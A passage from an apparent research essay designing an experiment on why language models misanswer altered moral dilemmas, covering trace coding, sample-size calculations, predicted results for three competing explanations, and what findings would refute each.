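The last is whether the model mentions the discrepancy. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers a starting point by classifying whether a model openly corrects a misleading element inserted into its reasoning or continues as if nothing had happened. The coder would also need to distinguish a model that calls the wording a mistake from one that notices the difference and accepts it. Coding the trace and the reply separately would reveal some silent repairs, in which the trace mentions a mistake but the reply doesn't.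 People should do at least part of this coding, given how often GPT-4o's judgments differed from human ones.

### How many items

Suppose the experimenter wants to tell an error rate of 20% from one of 40%. By convention, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting one that exists. The number of items needed in each cell is then

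$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.4 - 0.2)^2} \approx 78$$

or about 80. Each item can appear under all three flags in separate conversations, so the 24 cells require 640 different items and 1,920 prompts. Running each prompt several times makes the result for that item more precise, but it doesn't replace having more items.

Finding 80 famous moral dilemmas would be hard, so each original would have to supply several altered items. A model that fails one altered trolley problem will probably fail the next, so the second item adds less information. If each original supplies four items whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, to 128 items from 32 originals. The analysis also has to account for this grouping, as Fascendini and colleagues did with a *mixed-effects model*, a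 statistical method that lets the baseline error rate differ between models and between riddles.

Testing whether a flag works better on moral items than on non-moral ones means comparing two differences, which takes about twice as many items per cell as detecting a single difference of the same size.

### What each explanation predicts for the test

| Measure | Charitable misreading | Recall error | Moral shallowness |
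|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with a general flag | Nearly disappear | Fall slightly | Hardly change |
| Errors with the changed fact named | Nearly disappear | Fall sharply | Hardly change |
| Errors when the edit couldn't be a slip | Much rarer | Rarer only if the edit is easier to notice | Hardly change |
| Errors in an unfamiliar setting | Nearly disappear | Nearly disappear | Hardly change |
| Errors on non-moral items | Follow the same pattern | Follow the same pattern | Much rarer in unfamiliar settings |
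| Restated facts | Include the change, or correct it openly | Often come from the original | Include the change |
| Discrepancy | Mentioned as a slip, at least in the trace | Rarely mentioned | May be mentioned, but doesn't affect the verdict |

The row below uses invented numbers to show how this might work for one model on moral items. Unless the heading indicates otherwise, the setting is familiar, the edit could be a slip, and there is no flag.

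| | No flag | General flag | Changed fact named | Edit couldn't be a slip | Unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (invented) | 60% | 50% | 15% | 55% | 10% |

This model would mostly be making recall errors. It can solve the problem in a new setting and usually solves it when told the changed fact, but a general assurance doesn't help much. If that assurance works on every charitable reader, charitable misreading accounts for at most 10 of the 60 points. The 15% of errors that remain after the model is told the fact deserve a closer look, because some could be due to shallow moral reasoning.

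With 80 items in each cell, the drop from 60% to 15% would be unmistakable, but the drop from 60% to 50% could easily be chance. Detecting the smaller drop reliably would take nearly 400 items per cell. A test of the planned size could therefore show that charitable misreading isn't the main cause of the errors, but it couldn't show that misreading never happens.

### Results that would count against each side

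Defenders of the models would have to give up charitable misreading as the main explanation if errors were as common on edits that couldn't be accidental as on edits that could, and if the models described five living people when asked to restate the problem. Errors under a general flag would strengthen the case against charitable misreading but wouldn't settle it alone, because a model may give the flag little weight. The restatements and traces would help identify models that did.

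The claim that a model's moral reasoning is shallow would lose most of its support if the model made almost no errors in unfamiliar settings, or if it gave the right verdict as soon as someone stated the changed fact. The claim would also be weaker if the model made errors equally often on moral and non-moral items, though critics could still call the model careless.

The critics' case would be strongest if a model correctly restated that the five are dead, never suggested that the wording was a slip, and still sent the trolley over the living person to "save" them. It would also have to do the same with the burst pipe and answer equally difficult non-moral items correctly. If it failed the non-moral items too, the problem would be weak reasoning in general.

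Recall error can also be refuted. If errors were just as common in unfamiliar settings, or on dilemmas whose original text the model couldn't continue from memory, stored answers couldn't be the main cause. If a general flag removed nearly all the errors, and models that hadn't seen the flag had already called the odd wording a mistake, charitable misreading would be the better explanation.

The explanation for the wrong answers may differ between models and between items. One model might assume that swapped numbers in a trolley problem are a mistake, but recall the stock answer when the text says that the five people are dead. Another might get both right and fail only when the change involves consent. Averages can hide these differences. If a general flag removes every error on half of the items and none on the other half, the average will show a partial effect that occurs on no single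 item. The analysis should therefore let both the baseline error rate and the flag's effect vary between models and items, and the experimenters should publish the results for each item.
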